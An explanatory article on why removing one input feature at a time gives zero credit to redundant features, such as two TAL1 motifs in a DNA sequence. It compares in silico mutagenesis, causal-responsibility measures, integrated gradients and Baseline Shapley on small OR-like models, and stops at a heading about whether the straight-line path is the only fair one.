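# Why removing one feature at a time misses redundant features, and how path-based attribution credits both

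## What is being measured: features, baselines and credit

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by computing, for each part of the input, how much of the output that part accounts for. Researchers use these numbers to find the pixels behind an image label, the words behind a sentiment score, or the letters of a DNA sequence behind a prediction about what the sequence does in a cell.

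Genomics also provides a simple example where an obvious way of scoring features fails. TAL1 is a transcription factor, a protein that binds to DNA and helps switch genes on or off. It binds at a certain short DNA pattern, called a motif. Suppose a neural network classifies a stretch of DNA as "bound" whenever it contains a TAL1 motif, and one sequence contains two copies. Deleting either copy leaves the other in place, so the prediction stays "bound". Scoring each motif by the effect of deleting it therefore gives both a zero, although the two motifs are the whole reason for the prediction.

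### A linear model, where the methods agree

A *feature* is any part of the input, or of the model's internal state, whose contribution someone wants to measure. It can be a pixel, a single DNA letter or a whole motif. The *output* is one number that the model computes from the features, such as a probability of binding or the raw score that the network converts into a probability. In symbols, x is the list of feature values and f(x) is the output.

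The remaining terms are easiest to see on a model with no complications in it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula that predicts an investor's capital C in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The *gradient* of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Here the gradients are 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so the next dollar should go into x₂. But the gradients alone don't determine where a particular investor's capital came from. Someone who put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂ ends up with $115,000, of which $105,000 came from x₁.

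A claim about where the capital came from needs a point of comparison. The *baseline*, written x′, is the input that stands for "features absent". Here it is an investor who put in nothing and ends with nothing. An *attribution* is a number for each feature, representing its share of the output for one particular input. Most methods are designed to produce shares that add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is usually called completeness.

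*Ablation* replaces a feature with a neutral value, here its baseline of zero, and records how much the output changes. Removing x₁ reduces the capital by 105,000, from 115,000 to 10,000, and removing x₂ reduces it by 10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives the same two numbers, which add up to 115,000, the whole difference from the baseline. (Ancona and colleagues mistakenly print the smaller number as 1,000, but 10 × 1,000 is 10,000.)

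This agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers. In a linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount per unit regardless of the other features' values, so the gradient is the same everywhere and removing a feature always changes the output by the same amount. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare, including single ablation, give the same results on a linear model when the baseline is zero. They also found a near-linear model in practice. All the methods gave equivalent results on a very shallow network that classified the sentiment of IMDB reviews, because each word contributed independently of its context. So if two of these methods give different results for a prediction, the model is not behaving linearly there.

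Zero is such a natural baseline for money that it's easy to overlook that it is a choice. The choice is less obvious for DNA, which has no letter that means "nothing". In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which describes the DeepLIFT attribution method, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call the baseline the "reference" and advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They also point out that multiplying gradient by input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros.

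The choice of baseline can change every attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With (1, 0), x₁ receives 0 and x₂ receives 1, because only x₂ has changed. Both results are correct, but they describe different comparisons. The baseline matters in the same way for the TAL1 sequence. If the baseline has no motif, the output rises from "unbound" to "bound", and the motifs share the credit for that rise. If the baseline already contains the left motif, the output does not rise, so the shares must add up to zero.

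### Necessary, sufficient, redundant

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) defines a feature as *necessary* if removing it changes the model's decision, and as *sufficient* if introducing it changes the decision. By these definitions, each TAL1 motif is sufficient and neither is necessary.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends the definitions to sets of features and adds a tolerance, ε. A set is ε-sufficient if the average output stays within ε of the original output when the features in the set keep their values and reference values replace the rest. It is ε-necessary if the average output is within ε of the baseline output when reference values replace the features in the set and the rest keep their values. This is stricter than requiring only that the output change. Under this definition, the pair of TAL1 motifs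 is necessary because replacing both brings the prediction close to the baseline, which testing each motif alone would not show.

Necessity and sufficiency can also be matters of degree. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures the necessity of a feature value by how often changing that feature alone changes a classifier's output. It measures sufficiency by how rarely the output changes when that feature is held fixed and all the others vary. In the idealised TAL1 case, a motif would score zero for necessity and the maximum for sufficiency.

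Features are *redundant* when each is sufficient for the effect while the others are absent, so that none is necessary while another is present. Once the left motif is removed, the right one becomes necessary, although the right motif itself has not changed. Redundancy is therefore a relation between features in a given input, and examining one motif alone cannot reveal it.

A model that treats features this way is *OR-like*, after the logical operation OR. Its output is high when at least one of several features is present and hardly rises when more are added. If 1 stands for "bound" and 0 for "unbound", an ideal TAL1 model returns 1 for a sequence with the left motif, the right motif or both, and 0 for one with neither. A trained network will only approximate this, and a second motif may still raise its output a little. By contrast, Sarpong and Commey's product model is a logical AND, where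 both features are necessary and neither is sufficient.

Redundancy can also arise inside a network. In *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, a review of explanation methods in genetics, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) suggest that several neurons may carry the same feature because many trained networks are resistant to dropout, the random switching-off of units. They warn that perturbing such a network can understate how much the feature matters.

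All these terms describe the model, which may not correctly reflect whether two TAL1 motifs can replace each other in a living cell.

### In silico mutagenesis

In genomics, the standard form of single ablation is *in silico mutagenesis*. It copies a laboratory procedure called saturation mutagenesis, in which biologists make every possible single-letter change to a DNA sequence and measure the effect of each one. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn (2016), in *Basset*, made the same single-letter changes to the input of a trained network and recorded how each one changed the predicted accessibility of the DNA, meaning how open it is to proteins.

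Each position holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T, so there are three alternatives to try. Trying them all in a sequence of L letters takes 3L further predictions, or 3,000 for a sequence of 1,000 letters. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) gives the 3L figure and calls the method the gold standard for scoring mutations by computer.

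The result is a grid with four rows and one column per position. Papers differ in how they condense each column to score each position. Kelley and colleagues kept two scores, the largest fall and the largest rise. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* (2025) takes the average effect of the three substitutions and reverses its sign. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) subtracts the average prediction over all four letters from the prediction for the letter in question. In *fastISM*, Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) say in silico mutagenesis has the advantage of needing no "neutral" reference sequence. That is true, but each of these formulas still requires a choice of what to compare the letter with, although the choice is smaller and more local.

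Nair and colleagues also timed the method on a Basset-type network with a single output. It took 27.36 seconds to process 100 sequences of 1,000 letters, while gradient times input took 0.04 seconds. Doubling the length to 2,000 letters nearly quadrupled the time, to 100.44 seconds, because a longer sequence needs more runs and each run takes longer. Much of this work is avoidable because a one-letter change affects only a small region of the network's early layers. A program that recomputes just that region cut the 27.36 seconds to 2.70.

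For some models, in silico mutagenesis is faster than gradient methods. BPNet, a network that predicts a value for every position along the sequence, has about as many outputs as input letters. One run with a mutated letter shows the effect on all the outputs, whereas a gradient method needs a separate computation for each one. On BPNet, plain in silico mutagenesis took 46.09 seconds, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, took 4,399 seconds. Mutagenesis can still be slow on other models, and faster code reduces the running time, but it doesn't change the zero scores for the two TAL1 motifs.

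### Three questions

Whether zero was the wrong score depends on what the person computing it wanted to know. They might have been asking at least three different questions: whether the output would change without this feature, whether this feature alone would be enough to produce the output, or what share of the output it carries.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists a separate technique for each. One can remove features individually, include them individually, or compute the *Shapley value*, which is a feature's average effect over all orders of switching features one at a time from baseline to input value. With two motifs, there are two orders. Whichever motif is switched first raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching the other adds nothing, so each motif's average effect is ½.

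| Question | Procedure | Left motif | Right motif | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output change without it? | Remove it from the full sequence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Would it be enough alone? | Add it to the baseline sequence | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What share does it carry? | Divide the difference from the baseline | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The output rose by 1, and only the shares in the last row add up to 1. Each motif gets half because the shares must sum to the change in output and interchangeable features must receive equal shares. If one motif matched more strongly than the other, the equal-shares requirement would no longer apply, and the split would depend on the method's rule for dividing credit.

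No single pair of scores can serve all these purposes. Suppose the scores were meant to predict the loss from any removal. Removing either motif alone causes no loss, so each score must be 0. Removing both causes a loss of 1, so the scores must also add up to 1, which is impossible. One number per feature is not enough to record how features act together. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, outside the linear case, none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features.

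They also show that the questions have different answers on a real network, one that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and single ablation did not. Ancona and colleagues then blanked out pixels one by one, following each method's ranking. The ablation ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. They explain that any one pixel in the middle matters little while its neighbours are intact, though the group matters a good deal. This is the same situation as in the TAL1 example, but with more than two features.

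Attribution methods probably disagree partly because the questions get mixed up, though the choice of baseline and other settings also contribute. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two such explanations is correct.

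In silico mutagenesis is a sensible method for a geneticist who wants to know whether a patient's mutation in the left TAL1 motif will change the model's prediction, and zero is the right answer. But a biologist who wants a list of the motifs that the network responds to would get the same zero and wrongly leave out TAL1.

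## Why removing one feature at a time gives zero

### A network with two inputs

The zero has nothing to do with DNA in particular. Shrikumar and colleagues produce it with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden unit, h:

h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

y = 1 − h

The max(0, ·) operation is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Substituting the first line into the second gives y = min(1, x₁ + x₂). The output therefore rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat, which is called *saturation*.

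| x₁ | x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When the inputs are either 0 or 1, this network computes a logical OR. Both inputs are present in the last row. Removing x₁ leads to the third row and removing x₂ leads to the second, and y is still 1 in both, so both ablation scores are 0. Removing both inputs together changes y from 1 to 0.

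The middle column shows where the effect of a single removal disappears. Removing x₁ changes the input to the hidden unit's ReLU from −1 to 0, but the ReLU outputs 0 for both values, so everything after it stays the same.

The gradient is zero as well. By the chain rule, the gradient of y with respect to x₁ is the gradient of y with respect to h, which is −1, times the gradient of h with respect to x₁, which is 0 whenever x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, because small changes to a ReLU's negative input don't change its output. (Shrikumar and colleagues print the first factor as 0 in one place, but elsewhere they correctly call it negative.) Multiplying the gradient by the input, which is 1, still gives 0. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, so it would lose the −1 even if the ReLU were active.

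### Small steps and large steps

Ablation and the gradient both give zero here because they change one feature at a time from the actual input, and the output stays constant over that change. Ablation moves the feature all the way to its baseline, while the gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change.

The gradient therefore fails in more cases than ablation does. Suppose x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The output is 1, entirely because of x₁. Ablation correctly gives x₁ a score of 1, but the gradient is still 0. The zero gradient violates a requirement that Sarpong and Commey list as *sensitivity*: a feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero attribution.

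Many models flatten gradually instead of at a sharp corner. Take a model with one feature and the output f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993. The gradient at x = 1 is 5e^(−5), or 0.034, so gradient times input accounts for about 3% of the rise. The output had already reached 0.918 at x = 0.5, and the gradient at x = 1 doesn't measure that earlier rise.

Ablation gets this one-feature case right, with a score of 0.993. If a second feature feeds the same curve, so that f = 1 − e^(−5(x₁ + x₂)), the output is 0.99995 when both features are 1. Removing x₁ lowers it only to 0.99326, because x₂ alone keeps it on the plateau. The ablation score of x₁ drops from 0.993 to 0.0067, and the two features' scores add up to just over 1% of the total change.

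### Partial redundancy, and more than two features

Removing a feature gives a score of exactly zero only if the output doesn't change at all, so a small score is more likely in a trained network. Suppose either of two features alone raises the output from 0 to *a*, and both together raise it to *b*. Ablation gives each feature a score of *b* − *a*, so the scores add up to 2(*b* − *a*). If *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, each feature scores 0.1, and together they account for a fifth of the output. The scores add up to *b* only if *a* is half of *b*, which means the two effects are additive.

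The two-input network shows the transition if its inputs take values between 0 and 1:

| x₁ = x₂ | y | Ablation score of each | Sum of the two scores | Gradient for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the output saturates, stronger inputs get lower ablation scores. If a DNA model behaved like this, strengthening both copies of a motif would make both look less important.

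In practice, small scores easily become zeros because researchers studying the internals of neural networks often keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cutoff, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. This kind of search is fast but can miss some components. Mueller objects that a network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missing components may not be a random sample. The resulting picture of the network would then be skewed as well as incomplete.

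If each of k features is sufficient on its own, y = min(1, x₁ + … + xₖ), and removing any k − 1 of them leaves y unchanged. Removing features in pairs is therefore enough to detect two redundant features but not three. Testing every subset takes 2ᵏ runs, or 1,024 for ten features.

Ablation scores can also be zero when no feature is sufficient alone. Suppose the output is high only when at least m of the k features are present. If all k are present and k is greater than m, removing any one feature still leaves at least m, so every ablation score is zero. Once only m features remain, each one scores the full effect.

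### Start codons that hide each other

Linder, La Fleur and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks*, describe a biological case with this structure. Translation of messenger RNA into protein begins at a start codon, the three letters AUG. Some RNAs have additional AUGs upstream that can repress translation from the main one. Two nearby upstream AUGs may "hide" each other, because each can repress translation independently. In silico mutagenesis would therefore wrongly mark both as irrelevant, just as it would miss the two TAL1 motifs.

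Linder and colleagues tested several attribution methods on this kind of problem, using Optimus 5-Prime, a network that predicts how heavily ribosomes load onto an RNA, as a proxy for how efficiently the cell translates it. An upstream open reading frame consists of an upstream start codon and a stop codon in the same reading frame. The pair typically represses translation, but neither codon does so alone. The researchers generated artificial sequences with one, two or four overlapping frames by adding starts and stops, then checked whether each method's highest-scoring letters fell on those codons.

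With one start and one stop, nearly all the methods did well. As the number of frames grew, many of them began to miss stops that were redundant with one another. The element's logic predicts this, because in a sequence with one start and two stops, removing the start lifts the repression but removing either stop doesn't. Single ablation should therefore find the start and miss both stops. The Scrambler, a second network that Linder and colleagues trained to find small sets of important letters, often did considerably better. They designed both the test and the Scrambler. They also put the redundancy into the sequences on purpose, so the results don't establish how common the problem is in natural RNA.

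One natural example is the human variant rs1160558441, which creates a new upstream AUG inside an existing upstream open reading frame. Either element is enough to repress translation, so Optimus 5-Prime predicts that the variant has no effect, and changing one letter at a time fails to pick out the upstream start codons. The Scrambler marked both elements under a loose setting, but only the new AUG under a stricter setting that favoured smaller sets. A search for the smallest sufficient set can therefore also omit a redundant feature, though it will keep at least one.

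### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes that are each sufficient. Overdetermination is a well-known difficulty for theories that define causes by counterfactual dependence, which is what single ablation tests. *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) starts from Hume's remark that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers use the same idea in the "but-for" test, which counts faulty brakes as a cause of an accident if the accident would not have happened without them.

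In a standard example that Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so by the but-for test neither rock broke it. Mueller calls this "an uncomfortable conclusion" and argues that ablation leads to the same one about redundant parts of a neural network.

Lewis's theory goes beyond a single but-for test by also counting C as a cause of E if a chain of intermediate events connects them, with each event depending on the one before. By this definition, x₁ still isn't a cause of y in the two-input network. The only route from x₁ to y runs through h, and h doesn't depend on x₁ because it is 0 with or without it. Lewis later described it as obvious, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down.

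In a variant of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first, and the bottle is already broken when Billy's gets there. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The but-for test fails here too, but most people would now say that Suzy alone broke the bottle. Nothing in min(1, x₁ + x₂) corresponds to arriving first. Swapping the two inputs leaves the formula unchanged, so they play the same role at (1, 1).

### Testing a cause while the other is absent

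Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the but-for test by allowing it to take place under changed circumstances, which they call contingencies. Their definition applies to a model made of variables and equations. Somewhat simplified, X = x is an actual cause of an effect if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the effect both occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and a choice of values for them, such that (a) changing X under those values makes the effect disappear, and (b) leaving X as it was preserves the effect, even if only some of the variables in W take their new values and some of the variables outside W go back to their actual ones.
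3. The cause contains no superfluous parts.

To test x₁ in the two-input network, let W be x₂ and set it to 0. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 then changes y from 1 to 0, which satisfies (a). With x₁ kept at 1, y stays at 1 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, which satisfies (b). So x₁ is a cause, and by the same argument so is x₂. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Each match counts as a cause once the other is set to "not lit".

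With two features, this amounts to adding x₁ alone to the baseline and seeing whether the output rises. With three, the contingency can identify a cause to which removal and addition both give zero. In the human variant above, translation is repressed if the old start codon and its stop codon are both present, or if the new AUG is present. Removing the old start changes nothing, because the new AUG still represses translation. Adding the old start alone to a sequence without any of these elements also changes nothing, because it needs the stop codon. But if we remove the new AUG and keep the stop codon, translation is repressed only when the old start is present, so the old start counts as a cause.

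This approach requires searching for the right contingency. Chockler and Halpern cite a proof by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete even when every variable has only two values. No known algorithm avoids an exponentially long search in the worst case.

Condition (b) also took more than one attempt. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) recounts a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The first published definition made A's loading a cause of the death, since it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The later version excludes it because the prisoner lives if only C's shot is taken away, so A's loading was not enough. The equivalent mistake for RNA would be crediting repression produced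 by one AUG to a different, upstream start codon that has no stop codon.

Halpern's modification is stricter still, because a contingency can only hold variables at the values they actually had. Setting x₂ to 0 is therefore not allowed, and x₁ is no longer a cause by itself. The cause is the pair, x₁ = 1 together with x₂ = 1, and each input is "part of a cause". Halpern sees a possible advantage in distinguishing OR from AND this way, since in AND each input is a cause by itself. He also grants that calling each redundant input a cause may be an advantage of the older definitions.

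*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them. For the two-input network, the older and newer versions of these definitions both treat x₁ as relevant and differ only on whether it is a cause or part of one.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend the definition to measure how responsible each cause is. Let N be the smallest number of other variables that must change before the effect depends on X. The *degree of responsibility* of X is 1/(N + 1), or 0 if X isn't a cause. At (1, 1), the output depends on x₁ once x₂ is removed, so x₁ has a degree of responsibility of ½. The same is true of x₂, and of Suzy and Billy when the model includes only their throws and the bottle. With k features that are each sufficient,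 k − 1 must be removed before the output depends on the remaining one, so each has a degree of 1/k.

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, single ablation gives every voter zero, because switching one vote doesn't change the winner. But once five other voters have switched, the next vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6.

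The degree of responsibility measures how close a feature is to being necessary, so the ½ in the OR case is not half the credit for the output. Degrees need not sum to 1. The eleven in the unanimous election add up to 11/6, and the two inputs of an AND model each have a degree of 1, for a sum of 2. When k features are each sufficient, as in the OR case, the degrees match equal shares only by coincidence. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research on explanation, describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity".

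That review also reports experiments in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to judge how responsible individuals were for the result of a group task. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the answers better than a simple counterfactual model, which is roughly what single ablation is. People may not judge motifs or pixels the way they judge teammates, but many readers will probably take an ablation score of zero to mean that the feature played no part in the result, which the test can't show.

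### When zero is the right answer

Single ablation is still a valid test of whether a feature is necessary. At (1, 1), x₁ is not necessary, so zero is the correct result. Zero was also correct for the geneticist who asked about a mutation in one TAL1 motif.

Zero is also a more concrete answer than ½ in one respect. When the network's inputs are 0 or 1, its output is always 0 or 1, so no removal changes it by ½. If a score gave rs1160558441 half the credit for the repression, readers could easily conclude that the variant had lowered translation, when translation was already low.

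Chockler and Halpern suggest using degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If each of three components has a degree of ⅓, the system survives the failure of any two. Single ablation checks the most basic part of fault tolerance, which is whether the system survives any one failure. Engineers often hope for zeros in this test because a zero means the system still works without that component.

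The alternatives also require researchers to decide which contingencies count, and the history of the Halpern–Pearl definitions suggests that this is hard to get right. Under Halpern's own later definition, as under ablation, x₁ alone is not a cause. Mueller discusses the problem at length but still considers counterfactual tests the most practical option for neural networks, provided that researchers interpret them correctly.

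A feature with an ablation score of zero is unnecessary at that input, but the network may still use it. If we add a third input, x₃, that is connected to nothing, the ablation scores at (1, 1, 1) are 0, 0 and 0, so they do not distinguish x₃ from x₁ and x₂. Yet x₃ never affects the output, whereas x₁ does when x₂ is absent. Showing that a feature is unused requires testing it under every combination of the other features, and single ablation tests only one.

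The human variant still matters biologically. The model's logic implies that if a second mutation destroyed the stop codon of the old reading frame, translation would recover in a sequence without the variant but stay repressed in a sequence with it.

The misreading is most harmful when someone acts on several scores at once. Deleting every feature with a score of zero would remove all three inputs and drop the output from 1 to 0, even though each score was correct. Recomputing the scores after each deletion avoids this. Once x₁ is deleted, the score of x₂ rises from 0 to 1, so x₂ is kept. But the scores then depend on which feature is deleted first. If it were x₂, x₁ would get the score of 1 instead.

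## How adding up gradients along a path credits both features

At (1, 1, 1), neither single ablation nor the gradient distinguishes the unconnected input x₃ from x₁ and x₂. At (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), where the output is 0.4 and has not yet levelled off, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃. Integrated gradients includes these earlier gradients because it adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input, instead of using only the gradient at the end.

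### The formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies on the straight line between the baseline and the input. It is the baseline when α is 0 and the input when α is 1, and when α is 0.3 every feature has moved 30% of the way. Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient with respect to feature i at that point. Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of that gradient along the line. The factor in front of the integral is the distance the feature moved, so the attribution is the average gradient multiplied by that distance. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input therefore gets zero.

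Averaging makes no difference on a linear model, so the investor's attributions stay the same. On other models with a baseline of zero, the formula is gradient times input, but with the average gradient along the path instead of the gradient at the input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points.

### Two OR-like models, worked through

In the earlier example, y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The point a fraction α of the way along the line between them is (α, α), so the inputs sum to 2α, which reaches 1 at the halfway point.

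| α | x₁ + x₂ | y | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. Each feature moves a distance of 1, so each gets ½ × 1 = ½, and the two attributions add up to 1. The unconnected x₃ has a gradient of 0 everywhere on the line, so it gets 0. Integrated gradients therefore distinguishes x₃ from the two redundant inputs.

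The formula also works for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, where ablation succeeded but the gradient failed. The line now runs through the points (2α, 0). The gradient for x₁ is 1 until α = ½ and 0 afterwards, and x₁ changes by 2, so its credit is 2 × ½ = 1. x₂ doesn't change, so its credit is 0.

A second OR-like model has no corner and no flat region:

y = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The function y = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ gives the same outputs as min(1, x₁ + x₂) when the inputs are 0 or 1, but different ones in between. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of two independent events, y is the probability that at least one happens. The gradient for x₁ is 1 − x₂, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its average is ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½, so each feature again gets ½.

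Adding up gradients also credits both features when the model saturates gradually. In the model 1 − e^(−5(x₁ + x₂)), where ablation gave each feature 0.0067, the gradient with respect to each feature at (α, α) is 5e^(−10α). Its average over the line is about 0.49998, so each feature gets half of the total change.

### Why the attributions add up

The attributions in all these examples satisfy completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

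Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at the point α of the way along the line. As α increases, every feature moves at once, feature i at the speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where the gradients are those at that point. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The right side becomes the sum of the integrated gradients. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′).

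For the OR network this difference is 1, so the two attributions can't both be zero. This holds even if the output is flat around (1, 1), because the output has to rise somewhere along the line from the baseline to the input. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, though, so the pairs (1, 0), (0.7, 0.3) and (5, −4) satisfy it as well as (½, ½) does.

This proof has a gap if the model contains ReLUs, because the standard theorem needs a function with a gradient everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by requiring only that the function be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so averaging its slope would give 0 instead of 1.

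Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stricter conditions. First, the model's output must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This rules out the staircase but not ordinary ReLU networks. Second, the model must have a gradient at almost every point on the line itself. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the corner of min(1, x₁ + x₂) only once, at α = ½, so that function meets the second condition. The corner of max(x₁, x₂) runs along the entire line, so the formula is undefined.

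### The split depends on the path

Nothing in the proof requires the line to be straight. We could move from baseline to input along any reasonably smooth path, multiply each gradient by the speed of the feature at that moment, and add up the results. Sundararajan and colleagues call the methods that do this *path methods*. Writing γ(t) for the position at time t, the attribution is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

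and the same argument shows that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). The total stays the same on every path, but the shares don't.

Suppose we raise x₁ from 0 to 1, then raise x₂. The output rises from 0 to 1 while only x₁ is changing, so x₁ gets all the credit. The output is already at its maximum when we raise x₂, so x₂ gets none. Raising x₂ first reverses the result. Paths between these two extremes give intermediate splits. For example, on the curve x₂ = x₁², x₁ is larger than x₂ between the endpoints and gets more of the credit.

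| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | min(1, x₁ + x₂): credit to x₁, x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂: credit to x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 0.618, 0.382 | 0.667, 0.333 |
| Straight line | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

For min(1, x₁ + x₂), x₁'s credit is its value when the sum reaches 1 along the path. After that, neither feature gains more credit.

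Lerma and Lucas show the same dependence on the path with the AND-like product x₁x₂. If we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the credit for x₁ is the area under the path and the credit for x₂ is the area above it. On the curve x₂ = x₁², x₁ gets only a third of the credit. The feature that increases early therefore gets less credit under AND, because the output stays low until the other feature increases too, whereas it gets more under OR, because one feature is enough to raise the output.

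So the equal split isn't something that integrated gradients discovers about the OR network. It comes from moving both features at the same pace.

### Averaging over orders gives the Shapley value

Averaging over both orders also treats the features equally. The result is the Shapley value, which is again ½ for each feature. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write it out for two features:

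Shapley value of x₁ = ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing x₁ from the full input, and the second is the effect of adding x₁ to the baseline. So with two features, the Shapley value is the average of the single-ablation score and the insertion-test score. For either TAL1 motif, these scores are 0 and 1, so the Shapley value is ½.

With n features, the formula has a term for every set S of other features that might already be present. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) weight each term by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before the one being scored. They call this version Baseline Shapley because an absent feature takes its baseline value.

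The name "Baseline Shapley" distinguishes this method from several others also called "Shapley value". One common version replaces an absent feature with what we would expect from the data, given the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi applied that version to a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model did not use seven of the ten, but they still received nonzero scores because they were correlated with the others. Baseline Shapley gave them zero, so it is clearly better for telling redundant features from unused ones, such as x₁ from x₃.

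The drawback is cost. There are n! orders, and each one takes n runs of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a 100-by-100 image, where n is 10,000, so that even a single order takes 10,000 runs. They also worry that switching features one at a time produces mixtures of baseline and input unlike anything the network saw in training. (The straight line has a similar problem with DNA, since halfway along it every letter is only half present.)

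The two methods often give the same or similar results. Feng and colleagues prove that they agree on any model built from functions of single features plus products of different features, provided the single-feature functions have gradients. One such model is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so the methods agree on it at every input and baseline. Feng and colleagues also generated 10,000 data points from each of two known functions, trained ReLU networks on them, and compared the two methods at 100 points. They judged the differences modest, though they describe the simulations as limited. They prefer Baseline Shapley because it also works on models made of decision trees, where integrated gradients doesn't apply.

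### Is the straight line the only fair path?

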